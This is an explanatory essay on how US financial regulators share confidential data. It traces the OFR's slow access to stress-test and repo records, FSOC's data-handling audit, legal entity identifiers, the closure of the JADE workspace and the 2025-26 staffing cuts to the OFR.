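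Regulators might have little time to exchange information. In AIG's case, the Federal Reserve authorized its rescue loan only 36 days after the New York Fed met OTS to ask about the company's cash needs. Officials who lacked a secure way to exchange the figures would have had to send them through systems they considered inadequate or decide without them. Either could be disastrous, and CIGFO wanted the council to avoid having to make that choice.

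It therefore suggested that FSOC consider a contingency plan for exchanging high-impact information quickly and safely in a crisis, and that the plan include the state and independent members. It did not specify the plan's other contents. One cheap option would be to let cleared officials read the records at the Treasury without taking copies, since most of the extra cost came from storing them elsewhere.

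CIGFO offered this as a suggestion. It made no formal recommendations, reasoning that FSOC was still evolving and had several projects under way.

Christopher Meade, the Treasury's acting general counsel, replied for the council on June 12, 2012, and pointed to the MOU, the bylaws and a project to align the agencies' labels. Meade wrote that the members and their agencies would review how to address issues with high-impact data "should such issues arise".

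This answer has some merit, since no agency had yet rated any of its FSOC information as high, and the council could have spent a lot of money preparing to protect data that never appeared. But a plan costs far less than a new computer system, and the auditors had warned that it might be too late to prepare by the time the issue arose. In the final report, CIGFO said it "would reiterate the value of preparing for that possibility".

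### What happened after the audit

FSOC had started working on the labels before the auditors finished. By March 2012 its Data Committee, made up of staff from the members and their agencies, was coordinating a project on how to classify, mark and handle data. The OFR expected to draft its own scheme during fiscal year 2012, then work with the other members in fiscal year 2013 on either one common scheme or a table matching each agency's labels to the others'. The table would have been easier, because no agency would have had to relabel its files.

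FSOC's staff asked for more detail on the differences the audit had found, and CIGFO agreed to supply it. In September 2012, GAO reported that the Data Committee's project was addressing those differences.

There is little evidence of what happened after that. CIGFO's *Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight Meeting Minutes* (2013) record a presentation by the head of FSOC's staff office a week before fiscal year 2013 ended. It covered the budget, staffing and Form PF, but the minutes do not mention the labels. CIGFO's *Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight Meeting Minutes* (2014) note that Richard Berner, then the OFR's director, had told senators that the 2012 audit was very helpful for the office's work on data security. This is good evidence that the OFR used the audit, but not that the agencies ever agreed on labels.

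The charters of FSOC's committees suggest they may not have. Under FSOC's *Charter of the Systemic Risk Committee of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2015), non-public information need only be "clearly identified as confidential". Participants must protect it in line with the law, their own agency's policies and the MOU. This is much the same arrangement the auditors examined in 2012. The Data Committee's charter of December 2021 repeats those terms, and its list of duties includes data standardization but not classification or marking.

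None of these documents shows that the agencies completed the project. They might have done so without announcing it, since agencies do not need to publish a guide to handling sensitive records.

The federal government was meanwhile trying to solve the same problem across all its agencies. In November 2010 President Obama had ordered agencies to replace their improvised labels with one system for "controlled unclassified information", meaning sensitive information that is not classified for national security reasons, and had put the National Archives in charge. The program was still incomplete when the auditors reported, so they advised FSOC to find its own solution in the meantime. The National Archives issued its government-wide rule in 2016. Common labels could settle what a federal agency should call a record, but they would not by themselves give the council a crisis plan, and a federal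 order does not apply to state regulators' own files.

CIGFO's members discussed the protection of non-public information in the year after the 2012 audit, according to CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2013), but that year's audit examined how FSOC designates the firms that process payments and trades. In September 2013 the members approved four more topics, including one on cybersecurity recommendations, but none repeated the 2012 audit. In its next audit, CIGFO (2014) encouraged FSOC to release more data to the public while continuing to protect confidential information.

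The published record through 2014 contains no second review of the agencies' controls or contingency plan for high-impact data. The decision to make no recommendations in the 2012 audit may have contributed to this. By 2014, CIGFO was checking what FSOC had done about certain audit recommendations, but the 2012 audit had given it none to check.

The 2011 MOU remained in force, but agencies could separately negotiate firmer terms for a particular dataset. The CFTC's 2020 MOU with the OFR prevails over the 2011 MOU where the two conflict.

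## How the OFR obtained data, and why access took years

The OFR obtained its most important confidential data in three ways. Congress ordered the SEC to share the data it collects on hedge funds and other private funds. After years of negotiation, the Federal Reserve agreed to share the files that large banks submit for its stress tests. And the OFR used its own legal powers to collect repo records from companies.

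Direct collection was by far the slowest of these, even though other agencies can refuse the OFR and companies cannot. The OFR drew attention to the lack of repo data in 2012 but could not fully see a large part of the market until July 2025, whereas the stress-test files took roughly three years. Weak legal powers can therefore be only part of the reason the office waited so long.

### Form PF

Section 404 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which is separate from the sections that created FSOC, lets the SEC require reports from private fund advisers. Unlike section 112(d), it requires the SEC to make available to FSOC any reports that FSOC decides it needs to assess the risk a fund poses to the financial system. FSOC must keep the reports as confidential as the SEC does.

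GAO noted in 2012 that the SEC had to consult FSOC when deciding what to collect from certain advisers for this purpose. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) adopted Form PF in October 2011, and the largest advisers began filing it in 2012. Filers report their funds' size, borrowing and investments. Advisers to large hedge funds report in more detail and file every quarter.

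Even with this order from Congress, the OFR obtained the data through an MOU with the SEC, according to Feldberg. Section 404 gives the records to FSOC and does not mention the OFR. It also leaves open practical questions such as which analysts may read the records and what they may publish.

Feldberg doesn't say when the OFR gained access to Form PF data. The head of FSOC's staff office briefed inspectors general on Form PF in September 2013, so the agencies were at least discussing it by then. Feldberg singles out the stress-test data as taking several years to negotiate, which suggests that access to Form PF data took less time.

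### The stress-test files

To run its stress tests of large banks, the Federal Reserve collects a set of forms called the FR Y-14. According to its *OMB Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing information collection* (2015), each bank projected its losses and capital under several economic scenarios twice a year. Every quarter it reported its loans, securities, trading positions and exposures to counterparties, and every month it reported on individual mortgages and credit card accounts. Each bank made as many as 18 filings a year, and the Federal Reserve estimated that the banks together spent about 775,000 hours a year on them.

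Congress had told the OFR to evaluate and report on stress tests but had not ordered the Federal Reserve to hand over the forms containing the test data. In August 2013, the OFR's panel of outside advisers urged it to do "whatever it takes" to get them (Financial Research Advisory Committee, *Research Subcommittee*, 2013). They argued that the OFR could not evaluate a test without the data behind it. They also thought the forms could help the office map which banks were exposed to which counterparties and estimate how much borrowing there was across the system.

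The Federal Reserve made the plan public two years later, on September 16, 2015, in *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2015). The notice was a routine one about changes to the forms, which 33 banks were then filing. The Federal Reserve wrote that the OFR had asked for access and that it planned to agree "in light of the assurances of confidentiality from the OFR". It added that sharing the forms would not waive any legal privilege, citing two older banking laws, although the Dodd-Frank Act has a similar clause.

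Banks and the public had 60 days to respond. Five trade associations sent two letters between them, mostly about a new requirement for senior executives to vouch for the data. The Federal Reserve's final notice, *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2016), reports only one comment on the OFR's access. The commenter did not object, but asked the OFR to publish summaries of the data so that banks could learn from them too.

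The OFR's agreement with the Federal Reserve is dated May 27, 2016, almost 34 months after the advisers' recommendation. The comment period took two of those months. Most of the delay came before the public notice, while the two agencies were dealing with each other in private, and there is little public record of what they disagreed about.

The terms are easier to find, because the OFR had to assess the effect on people's privacy. The Treasury Department's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2016) estimates that the files covered about a million mortgages and credit cards. They included street addresses, credit scores, incomes and bankruptcy histories, but no names or Social Security numbers. Someone with a property register could still have matched many of the mortgages to the homeowners.

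The agreement therefore barred OFR staff from combining the files with other data to identify people. Only OFR researchers who needed the files for their work and FSOC staff with a need to know could access them. The OFR could not share the files with anyone outside the Treasury without the Federal Reserve's consent.

### Repo, from the pilots to the 2019 rule

No agency had a full set of records on repos to give the OFR, and this gap was well known. Repo lenders had abandoned the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, and the OFR listed repo and securities lending among the missing data in its first annual report, in 2012. FSOC recommended in 2014 that the OFR and member agencies fill both gaps.

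In 2015 the OFR and the Federal Reserve, with the SEC's support, ran two pilot data collections. Nine bank holding companies and seven securities lending agents took part voluntarily. The OFR published the results in 2016. Both the OFR and FSOC intended the pilots to lead to permanent collections. According to Feldberg, participants seemed to appreciate how careful the agencies had been.

The OFR and the Federal Reserve then narrowed the project. They dropped securities lending, which accounted for roughly two-fifths of AIG's losses in 2008 before its rescue. They kept repo, but only trades that go through a clearinghouse, a company that stands between borrower and lender and guarantees the deal to both. One clearinghouse handled all of these trades, so the OFR needed data from only one company. The OFR issued the rule in early 2019 and began collecting data later that year.

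The Federal Reserve needed these data for its own work. Regulators wanted to replace LIBOR, a discredited interest rate that banks used to price trillions of dollars of mortgages and other products, with a rate based on actual repo trades. Richard Berner, then the OFR's director, described the joint effort to Congress in December 2017 (House Committee on Financial Services, *Examining the Office of Financial Research*, 2018). The cleared part of the project may have survived because a member agency wanted the data by a certain date, while nobody had as urgent a use for records of the trades that firms arranged directly with each other.

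### What regulators could not see in March 2020

In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, investors sold so many US Treasury securities that the market, normally one of the easiest in the world to trade in, came under severe stress. Officials did not know who was selling, which firms had borrowed too much in the repo market, or who would lose money if those firms failed.

Repo records would have helped because hedge funds often buy Treasury securities with money they borrow through repos. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds with $2 million of its own money and $98 million it borrowed. If the bonds lose 2 percent of their value, the fund has nothing left. Before then, its lenders may ask for more collateral, and the fund may have to sell bonds to raise it, which pushes prices down further. A regulator with a record of each loan could see which funds had borrowed this heavily.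 According to Feldberg, a senior New York Fed official said later in 2020 that data on uncleared bilateral repos would have helped the Federal Reserve assess this kind of borrowing.

Other sources did not fill the gap. Securities dealers reported their Treasury trades to the authorities, but banks did not. Form PF covered hedge funds, but even the largest advisers had 60 days after the end of a quarter to file it, so the SEC might not have received a fund's end-of-March position until late May. The OFR gave FSOC data and analysis on the markets under stress, but it lacked some records because nobody had collected them.

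The Federal Reserve restored confidence anyway, with huge lending programs and a promise to buy assets it had never bought before, including corporate bonds. Feldberg argues that better information might have allowed a more targeted response. That is plausible but hard to test. The Fed had to act within days, and officials who knew exactly which funds were selling might still have supported the whole market.

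The main problem in March 2020 was that no agency had the bilateral repo records. More sharing between agencies would not have solved it, unlike the problem with AIG in 2007. Congress had given the OFR the power to collect these records ten years earlier, and the OFR's own pilot had shown how to do it.

### What the 2024 rule added

The OFR issued its rule on uncleared bilateral repos in May 2024, according to its presentation *Meeting the Data Mission* (2024). Reporting began in stages, and the data became fully available to the office in July 2025. The presentation lists only two current collections, both on repo, so the OFR still had no collection on securities lending nine years after the pilots.

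The bilateral data cover more than two-fifths of the repo market that regulators can now see. They added over $5 trillion to the about $7 trillion that was already observable, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal year 2027. No US regulator had these data before.

An early use of the records shows the value of having both parts of the market together. The SEC has ordered firms to move many repos on Treasury securities into clearing. The OFR's *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* reports that the world's most important banks cleared 55 percent of their Treasury repos in December 2025. The share soon fell back to about 45 percent, roughly its September level.

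The researchers suggest that the banks were trying to lower a capital charge. US banks in this group must hold extra capital based partly on their size and connections at the end of the year, and clearing repos can reduce the amount. If so, an SEC official who looked only at December would have overestimated these banks' progress in complying with the new clearing rule. The pattern matters to both the SEC, which wrote that rule, and the Federal Reserve, which sets the capital charge, but neither could have found it in the data on cleared trades alone.

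### Passing the data on

How widely the OFR can share data depends on how it got the data. The office collected the repo records itself, so it can give them to any member agency that needs them for its work. Until recently, it also ran a shared computing platform where staff of member agencies could analyze data. The public gets totals, which the OFR has published for cleared repos since 2020.

The stress-test files are much harder to share. If an SEC economist wanted to compare them with hedge fund records, the OFR would have to ask the Federal Reserve first. This is called originator control, and it is stricter than section 153, which requires FSOC's permission.

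The Federal Reserve's veto is also hard to reconcile with section 154, which requires the OFR to give member agencies the data they need. An agency could argue that the OFR had no right to promise that veto. But the Federal Reserve did not have to share the files at all, and would probably have refused if the OFR had insisted on this reading of section 154.

The OFR publishes the Hedge Fund Monitor, which gives the public totals for the industry without exposing any one fund's positions. A supervisor with a question about a particular fund still needs the underlying records.

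By 2020 the OFR had signed more than 50 MOUs with federal, state and foreign regulators and others. One of these, signed with the CFTC in March 2014, was meant to improve data quality, according to the Treasury Department's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR)* (2014). The number of MOUs shows how much negotiating the OFR did, but it is a poor measure of how much data the office received, since an agreement may cover a single dataset or none.

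A central office should save agencies much of this work if it is free to pass their data on. Ten agencies that each wanted to exchange data with all the others would need 45 separate agreements, but they would need only ten if each sent its data to the OFR instead. If every agency keeps a veto, as the Federal Reserve did, each new recipient requires another request to the agency that supplied the data, and most of the benefit disappears.

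When analysts combine datasets, the conditions on each also apply to the result. If the OFR used the stress-test files and Form PF to work out which banks had lent most to a struggling hedge fund, it would have to satisfy both the Federal Reserve's terms and the SEC's before showing the answer to anyone else.

Feldberg wanted a single agreement among all the agencies, based on shared principles. FSOC's members already had the 2011 MOU, but it did not commit any of them to share data. A broader agreement could, but it would be hard to write one that suits both bank forms containing home addresses and a list of derivatives trades. Separate agreements let the Federal Reserve add a ban on identifying borrowers, which would make no sense for most of the OFR's other data.

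### Testing the explanations for delay

Advisers, banks and repo traders supplied the data in all three cases at regulators' request, so vendor licenses do not explain the delays. Such licenses often prevent an agency that has paid for a commercial database from sharing it with one that has not. This could matter for the OFR's early risk indicators, some of which came from databases it had bought.

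Limits on how data can be used explain the delays somewhat better. Regulators sometimes collect data for one specific use and cannot easily justify another. This was no obstacle for Form PF, because Congress had named risk to the financial system as a reason for collecting it, or for repo data, which the OFR collected for its own purposes. The Federal Reserve, however, had collected the FR Y-14 to supervise banks. The OFR tied its request to its duty to evaluate stress tests, and the Federal Reserve publicly told the banks about the new use. This was sensible, but it took only a few months, so limits on use explain only a small part of the delay.

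Legal doubt is also a weak explanation for such long waits. The Dodd-Frank Act plainly authorized the Federal Reserve to share its files with FSOC. Doubt about whether this authority covered the OFR, and the penalties for improper sharing, were reasons to want a written agreement, but lawyers would not normally need three years to write one.

For the stress-test files, fear of leaks fits the evidence better. The Federal Reserve said its decision depended on the OFR's promises of confidentiality, and nearly every term that the privacy assessment describes governs who may see the files or what they may do with them. An agency with sensitive records also had good reason to wait until the OFR was better established. GAO found in September 2012 that the OFR was still expanding its security controls. The office had 112 employees then, up from seven in the spring of 2011, and no confirmed director.

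But the same concern cannot explain the long delay over bilateral repos. By late 2019, the OFR was receiving confidential records of cleared repos every day. If companies and regulators trusted it with those, they had no obvious reason to think it would mishandle records of uncleared ones.

Industry resistance explains more of the delay for repo data than for the stress-test files. The banks' trade associations had an open invitation to object to the OFR's access to the stress-test files, and did not. Reporting on bilateral repos would have imposed new costs on many firms, and Feldberg wrote in 2020 that the OFR would need a director "willing to resist industry pushback" to revive the idea. He does not describe particular lobbying campaigns, so it is hard to say how strong the resistance was. Firms could also wait, because the OFR had lost much of its political support. In 2017 the House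 committee that oversees the OFR passed a bill to abolish it, and Berner told the committee that the OFR's staff were working under "existential threats".

Former OFR officials tend to favor a final explanation, that agencies were protecting their own authority. Feldberg says that some member agencies undermined the office, sometimes aggressively, though he does not name them. His best evidence is Federal Reserve governor Randal Quarles's remark that sharing data more widely produces more people with differing opinions.

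The remark is revealing, but it comes secondhand from a seminar. Quarles also joined the Federal Reserve in October 2017, more than a year after the stress-test agreement, so the remark cannot explain why his predecessors hesitated.

Still, they had some reason to expect unwelcome opinions. The OFR published research, based on other data, that questioned the Federal Reserve's stress tests. One paper found that the tests might miss some of the ways banks depended on each other through credit default swaps, as American Banker's *Stress Tests May Undercount Counterparty Exposures* reported. Another, by a consultant to the office, found that banks' projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were so closely correlated that the tests might be growing less informative. A 2013 OFR report also concluded that asset managers, whom the SEC regulates, could threaten the financial system, and the SEC was among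 its critics.

An official might reasonably worry that if two agencies publish different views of a bank's health, depositors may not know whom to believe, and only one of the agencies will have to deal with the consequences. But Congress gave the OFR the job of evaluating other agencies' stress tests, and its evaluations would be of little use if it never disagreed with those agencies. In 2007, AIG's supervisors needed a second opinion and didn't have one.

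Turf protection may well have slowed the negotiation over stress tests, but it did not prevent an agreement. Both the Federal Reserve and the SEC eventually shared their data with the OFR, which had criticized them or companies they regulated. Turf protection is a weaker explanation for bilateral repo, where no agency had records to guard. The better explanation there is that the OFR lacked the political backing to impose a large new reporting duty, and no powerful agency needed the data enough to push for it.

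In 2012, GAO pointed out a related weakness in how FSOC looked for new dangers. FSOC mainly asked each agency's staff to suggest some, and in December 2011 they suggested 40. GAO said this could miss any risk the agencies had not already spotted, and recommended that FSOC collect and share a common set of risk indicators. Requests for data have the same problem. An agency will push hard for records it knows it needs, as the Federal Reserve did for the LIBOR replacement, but perhaps no one will ask for the records that would reveal an unfamiliar danger.

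### The subpoena the OFR did not use

The OFR might have avoided its negotiation with the Federal Reserve by demanding the same figures from the banks and subpoenaing them if they refused. According to Feldberg, it had never used a subpoena as of December 2020. Its budget report for fiscal year 2027, which reviews the office's work in 2025, does not mention one, but this is only weak evidence that it still has not used one.

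A subpoena for the stress-test forms would have been hard to justify. The law requires the OFR to rely on data that regulators already hold whenever possible, and the Federal Reserve held these forms. The banks could have replied that the completed forms were the Federal Reserve's confidential supervisory information, which they were not free to disclose. The OFR also depended on member agencies for much of its data, so it could not risk a conflict with the most powerful of them.

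For repo, the OFR chose to write rules. That was also reasonable, since a rule can require daily reports from a whole market, while a subpoena is better suited to a single company that will not cooperate. Feldberg agrees that the subpoena should be a last resort, but thinks the OFR should be willing to use it. The OFR had gone ten years without issuing one, so a company could understandably ignore the threat.

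### The agencies' case for caution

The agency that collects data takes most of the blame if the data leak. If someone at the OFR had lost the stress-test files, the banks would have complained first to the Federal Reserve, which had required them to hand over the files. Bankers might then have told its examiners less, and the Federal Reserve would still have had to supervise them. The OFR does not supervise banks, so it had less to lose. It also stood to gain more, because it would get the credit for any discovery it made in the files.

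This imbalance means that an agency can refuse to share without being selfish or unreasonable. It will weigh the risk against its own benefit, which may be small even when the value to the country is large. Better security at the OFR would reduce the risk but would not increase the Federal Reserve's benefit from sharing.

The OFR could also have misread the files. In the same notice that announced the OFR's access, the Federal Reserve reported finding "material inaccuracies" in what banks had submitted. Its staff worked with the forms all year and could call a bank to ask about a strange number. The OFR, new to the forms, might have mistaken a reporting error for a hidden loss, and a warning based on that error could have hurt a healthy bank. This risk supports Tarullo's argument that the agency responsible for a firm should collect its data. It also suggests that the agency could lend the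 recipient someone who knows the forms instead of refusing access.

These are good reasons for attaching conditions, but they do not justify so long a delay, because the conditions the agencies eventually agreed on were fairly ordinary. The OFR would limit access to people who needed it, leave borrowers unidentified and ask before sharing the files further. The two agencies could have written those terms in 2013. If the OFR's security was not yet good enough for the Federal Reserve, the Federal Reserve could have told the OFR what to fix and promised access once it had done so.

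Feldberg proposes that whenever an agency issues a rule to collect data, it also explain how it will share the data, with sharing as the default. Companies could then object before they had filed anything, and the agencies would have to resolve their disagreements while the forms were still drafts. Form PF came closest to this. Before the first adviser filed the form, Congress had already decided that FSOC would receive the records.

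## The data inventory, the shared workspace and the shrinking of the OFR

Besides permission to use shared records, an analyst needs to know that the records exist, be able to recognize the same company in two sets of them, and have somewhere safe to work on both. The OFR helped build tools for all three needs. The most ambitious was an online workspace for analysts from every member agency, which the OFR closed in 2025, two years after launching it. The office lost almost half its staff that year.

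### Recognizing one borrower in two datasets

Firms and agencies often write the same company's name in different ways, and different companies can have very similar names. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code unique to one legal entity. Suppose an analyst has repo records from the OFR and a bank's report to the Federal Reserve, and wants to know how much a hedge fund called Cedar Ridge Master Fund owes.

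| Dataset | Name in the record | End of LEI | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo records | Cedar Ridge Master Fund Ltd. | 7K41 | $90 million |
| Bank's report | CEDAR RDG MSTR FD | 7K41 | $40 million |
| Bank's report | Cedar Ridge Fund LP | 2M08 | $25 million |

A search for the fund's exact name would find only the $90 million. A search that allowed for abbreviations might return all three rows and put the debt at $155 million. The codes show that the fund owes $130 million and that Cedar Ridge Fund LP is a different borrower.

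Even that total would be wrong if the bank's $40 million loan were already included in the $90 million in the repo records. To rule that out, the analyst would need a code for each loan as well as for each borrower. An LEI also identifies a single legal entity, not a corporate group. Each of Lehman's 209 subsidiaries would have needed its own LEI, and an analyst would still have had to work out which entities belonged to Lehman.

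The OFR led the adoption of the LEI in the United States, but an international foundation runs the system, and a committee of public authorities from more than 50 countries oversees it. The OFR took over as the committee's chair in fiscal year 2025. Companies pay a fee to get a code and another each year to renew it, while anyone can download the full list for free. By the end of fiscal year 2025, issuers had assigned more than 3 million codes worldwide, according to the OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*.

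### A list of what the agencies hold

The Interagency Data Inventory is a catalog of the data that FSOC's member agencies collect or buy. Each entry briefly describes a dataset and names the agency that collects it and the form the agency uses. The inventory does not contain the data itself, so a bank supervisor could learn from it that the SEC gathers information about hedge funds' borrowing on Form PF, but not which funds file the form or what they owe.

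Because the inventory reveals so little, it can be shared with everyone, which helps agencies ask for records they would not otherwise know about. It would have helped less with AIG. In 2007 a state regulator might have learned from such a list that OTS collected reports from Financial Products. But the regulator needed to know that OTS doubted the unit's valuations, which a list of forms would not show.

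### The Financial Data Transparency Act

An identifier is useful only if agencies ask for it. The federal financial regulators run more than 500 separate collections of information, in formats that range from tagged data files to PDF forms, according to GAO's *Regulatory Reporting Reform* (2026). In December 2022 Congress passed the Financial Data Transparency Act to make these collections more compatible. (This is the law that left the agencies' rules on sharing confidential information as they were.)

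The act requires nine agencies to first agree on joint standards, including a common identifier for companies. Most of them must then write their own rules applying the standards to the forms they use. The agencies published a proposal for the joint standards in August 2024 but missed the December 23, 2024 deadline, and GAO found that they still had no final rule on May 1, 2026.

GAO's description of how the agencies worked suggests one cause of the delay, though GAO did not blame any agency for it. Three working groups shared the leadership and made decisions by consensus. In earlier reviews, GAO had found that naming a leader speeds up decisions, although shared leadership can win more support. One group of specialists told GAO that people were a bigger obstacle than technology, because it is hard to get agencies to agree on definitions.

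The agencies finally published the joint rule on June 25, 2026, and it took effect on October 1. It adopts the LEI, although some commenters had objected that an identifier with an annual fee could not meet the act's requirement for an "open license". In the Federal Register's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026), the agencies replied that the license concerns the data, which anyone may use for free, and that the fees only cover costs. They dropped their proposed code for identifying individual financial instruments, which many commenters had opposed. An analyst may therefore find it easier to match a borrower across two datasets than to match the bonds it pledged.

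The Federal Housing Finance Agency's summary, *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards Final Rule* (2026), notes that reporting requirements will not change until the agencies act further. Whatever standards they adopt must take effect within two years of the joint rule, by about mid-2028. The agencies may also tailor the joint standards or choose different ones. If the SEC required LEIs on a form and a bank regulator did not, analysts would again have to match records by comparing names.

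Some evidence suggests that the effort is worthwhile. The SEC told Congress that machine-readable filings had let its enforcement staff check the accounts of thousands of companies, which led to charges against six. But the SEC was using its own data. Officials at other agencies told GAO that the savings from combining data across agencies would depend on how much the agencies shared, and the act does not require them to share it.

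### A workspace for every member agency

The OFR tried to give the agencies a place to work together. In July 2022 it announced a pilot in which selected staff of the Federal Reserve Board and the New York Fed could study public climate data on the OFR's powerful computers. The OFR judged the pilot a success and began building a larger version, the Joint Analysis Data Environment, or JADE (Office of Financial Research, *OFR Advances Data-and-Analytics Platform Following Successful Pilot*, 2023).

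JADE opened in July 2023. It ran in the cloud and provided software, computing power and data that the OFR had prepared for analysis. FSOC chose climate risk as the first subject, and members of its climate committee picked the first datasets, which included records of fires and floods. The OFR planned to add more data from government and other sources.

Researchers, analysts and support staff at any member agency could request access through a contact there. The Office of Financial Research expected to admit about three agencies each quarter, depending on how ready they were and what they wanted to study. By then JADE held commercial as well as public data. In fiscal year 2024 the office admitted more users and added datasets for research projects that FSOC had approved, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026*.

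The budget document does not name the added datasets, so some may have been confidential. But none of the OFR's descriptions of JADE mentions bank examination reports, stress-test files or the positions of individual hedge funds. JADE showed that agencies would use a common workspace for flood maps, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have put their most sensitive records there.

### How a workspace differs from sending copies

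If the OFR sends a dataset to ten agencies, there are ten copies to protect. Each agency has its own security and its own way of deciding who may read the files, and the OFR has to trust that all of them follow the rules. When a fund corrects a mistake in its report, all ten agencies have to replace the old figure. If one of them is careless, the OFR can stop sending it new data but has no practical way to take back what it already sent.

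In a shared workspace, analysts from the ten agencies log in to use a single copy of the data. The host can record what each person looks at, correct an error once for everybody and cut off a user within minutes. It can also check results before analysts take them out, so that an analyst may take an industry total but not the list of funds used to calculate it.

These advantages disappear if users can download or print the records, a danger CIGFO raised in its 2012 audit. Even if they cannot, they can remember what they read or photograph the screen.

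A shared workspace also concentrates the risk. In the earlier illustration, ten holders, each with a 2 percent yearly risk of a loss, together had about an 18 percent chance of at least one. A single workspace with the same security would have a 2 percent chance, but a breach might expose every dataset instead of just one. The workspace would therefore need better security than an ordinary agency, and every person with a login would be a possible source of a breach.

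A shared workspace also does not remove the need for permission. If the OFR had loaded the stress-test files into JADE, an SEC analyst would still have needed the Federal Reserve's consent to open them, because showing someone a file is a way of sharing it. The Federal Reserve might have agreed to this more readily than to sending copies, because it could later have withdrawn its consent and been confident that the SEC had no copy.

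### Why the OFR closed JADE

The OFR decommissioned JADE in 2025, citing "recent resource limitations" in its annual report. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 had listed the closure among $14.2 million of cuts to data purchases, contractors and technology. The cuts were meant to leave only what the law requires. The budget did not list JADE's cost separately.

Lack of money is a believable explanation, since the office was cutting almost everything at the time. JADE's focus on climate may also have made it more vulnerable, because the new administration did not regard climate change as a core concern for financial regulators. FSOC disbanded both of its climate committees in September 2025, but no official document links that decision to JADE, and the OFR had designed the workspace for other subjects too.

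The OFR still has an internal analysis system, which FSOC's staff and other Treasury officials may use for approved research. JADE, by contrast, was open to the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the other member agencies. Their analysts can still ask the OFR for data, but the OFR no longer runs a shared workspace for them.

### Who controls the OFR

Congress tried to give the OFR some independence by setting a fixed term for its director and funding the office from bank fees. The director sets the budget and staffing "in consultation with" the Treasury Secretary.

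These protections turned out to be weak. The President can remove the director without cause, and no director has served a full term, according to the Congressional Research Service. In practice the Treasury treats the consultation as a veto, according to Notes on the Crises' *The “One Big Beautiful Bill Act” Eliminates the Office of Financial Research* (2025). The bank fees kept the OFR out of Congress's yearly budget fights but did not protect it from whoever ran the Treasury.

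Since then, the OFR's size has changed with the administration. Kutler (2026) recounts in *U.S. Treasury’s Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* that the workforce fell from 210 to 152 in fiscal year 2018, during President Trump's first term, and that the office soon cut another 40 positions. It grew again under President Biden and had 205 employees by January 2025.

A few months later, Republicans in Congress tried to end its funding through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill of 2025. The version the House passed in May would have capped the bank fees at FSOC's average budget, about $16 million a year, when the two bodies together planned to spend $136 million. The bill did not mention abolishing the office, but if the Treasury had kept FSOC at its usual size, nothing would have remained for the OFR. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its procedures, ruled that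 the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out.

The Treasury then made much of the same cut without a new law. About 30 percent of the OFR's staff accepted offers to resign in exchange for months of paid leave, and others left on their own. By the end of September 2025 the office had 109 employees.

On March 2, 2026, it told the remaining staff, by then about 100, that layoffs would follow by mid-May and bring the total down to 70. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* calculated the full reduction at 64 percent, starting from 196 employees. (Starting from the 205 in the OFR's own annual report, it would be 66 percent.)

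The latest official figure for OFR staffing in late 2026 is the Treasury's estimate of 72 full-time equivalents, which are hours worked over a year converted into full-time jobs. The estimate is the same for fiscal year 2026 and fiscal year 2027, which began in October. It is a plan rather than a count of current staff, but it matches the layoff target of 70 OFR employees plus two Treasury lawyers.

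The OFR's fiscal 2027 budget is $61.962 million, $23.5 million below the year before. Almost all of the difference comes from severance pay and other one-time layoff costs that the OFR expected to pay in fiscal 2026, rather than from another steep cut. A better comparison is with fiscal 2024, when the office spent $119 million, nearly twice the 2027 budget.

### The argument over the cuts

Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, argued that the OFR duplicated other agencies' work. This is partly true. The Federal Reserve has its own financial stability division and reports on many of the same dangers. The Congressional Research Service noted that academics do similar research and that other organizations could rebuild the OFR's public risk measures, except those that rely on regulators' data.

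The duplication argument fails for uncleared repos, because the OFR collects records on them that no other US regulator has. If duplication had guided the cuts, the Treasury would presumably have protected the people who handle those records and cut more of the research, but its budget does roughly the reverse.

| Part of the OFR | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2027 (planned) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
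| Data Center | 29 | 10 | 66% |
| Technology Center | 68 | 22 | 68% |
| Research and Analysis Center | 40 | 24 | 40% |
| Leadership and support | 52 | 16 | 69% |
| Total | 189 | 72 | 62% |

The numbers are full-time equivalents, and the Treasury describes the split between centers as preliminary. It also plans to provide some services centrally, so part of the lost technical and support work may continue elsewhere in the department. Still, one current and one former employee told Government Executive that departures in 2025 had already reduced the data team to a few people.

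Cost is a weaker reason for shrinking the OFR than it first appears, because large banks pay for the office, not taxpayers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House provision would reduce the deficit by $292 million over ten years, but according to Notes on the Crises, that estimate depends partly on banks owing more tax once they stopped paying the fees. The banks would have saved money, but tens of millions of dollars a year is a small amount for companies with at least $250 billion in assets each.

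The Dodd-Frank Act plainly allows the OFR to demand data from financial companies, so critics' accusation that the office exceeded its authority by gathering such data is hard to sustain. Their accusation that it exposed the data to hackers and invasions of privacy is more serious, because the stress-test files alone include street addresses, incomes and credit scores. But cutting the office's staff does not reduce the amount of data it holds, and an office with a third of its former technical staff may well protect the same records less effectively.

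In June 2025 more than 50 former officials, executives and academics wrote to congressional leaders to defend the OFR. The signatories included former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen and former Treasury under secretary Nellie Liang. They argued that the office's research had helped the member agencies understand risks, and that weakening a source of early warnings would be a mistake because financial crises cost so much.

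Some of the signatories were defending their own work. Richard Berner had been the OFR's first director, and Yellen was Treasury Secretary while it expanded. Bernanke's signature may be better evidence, since he chaired the Federal Reserve, whose research the OFR supposedly duplicated.

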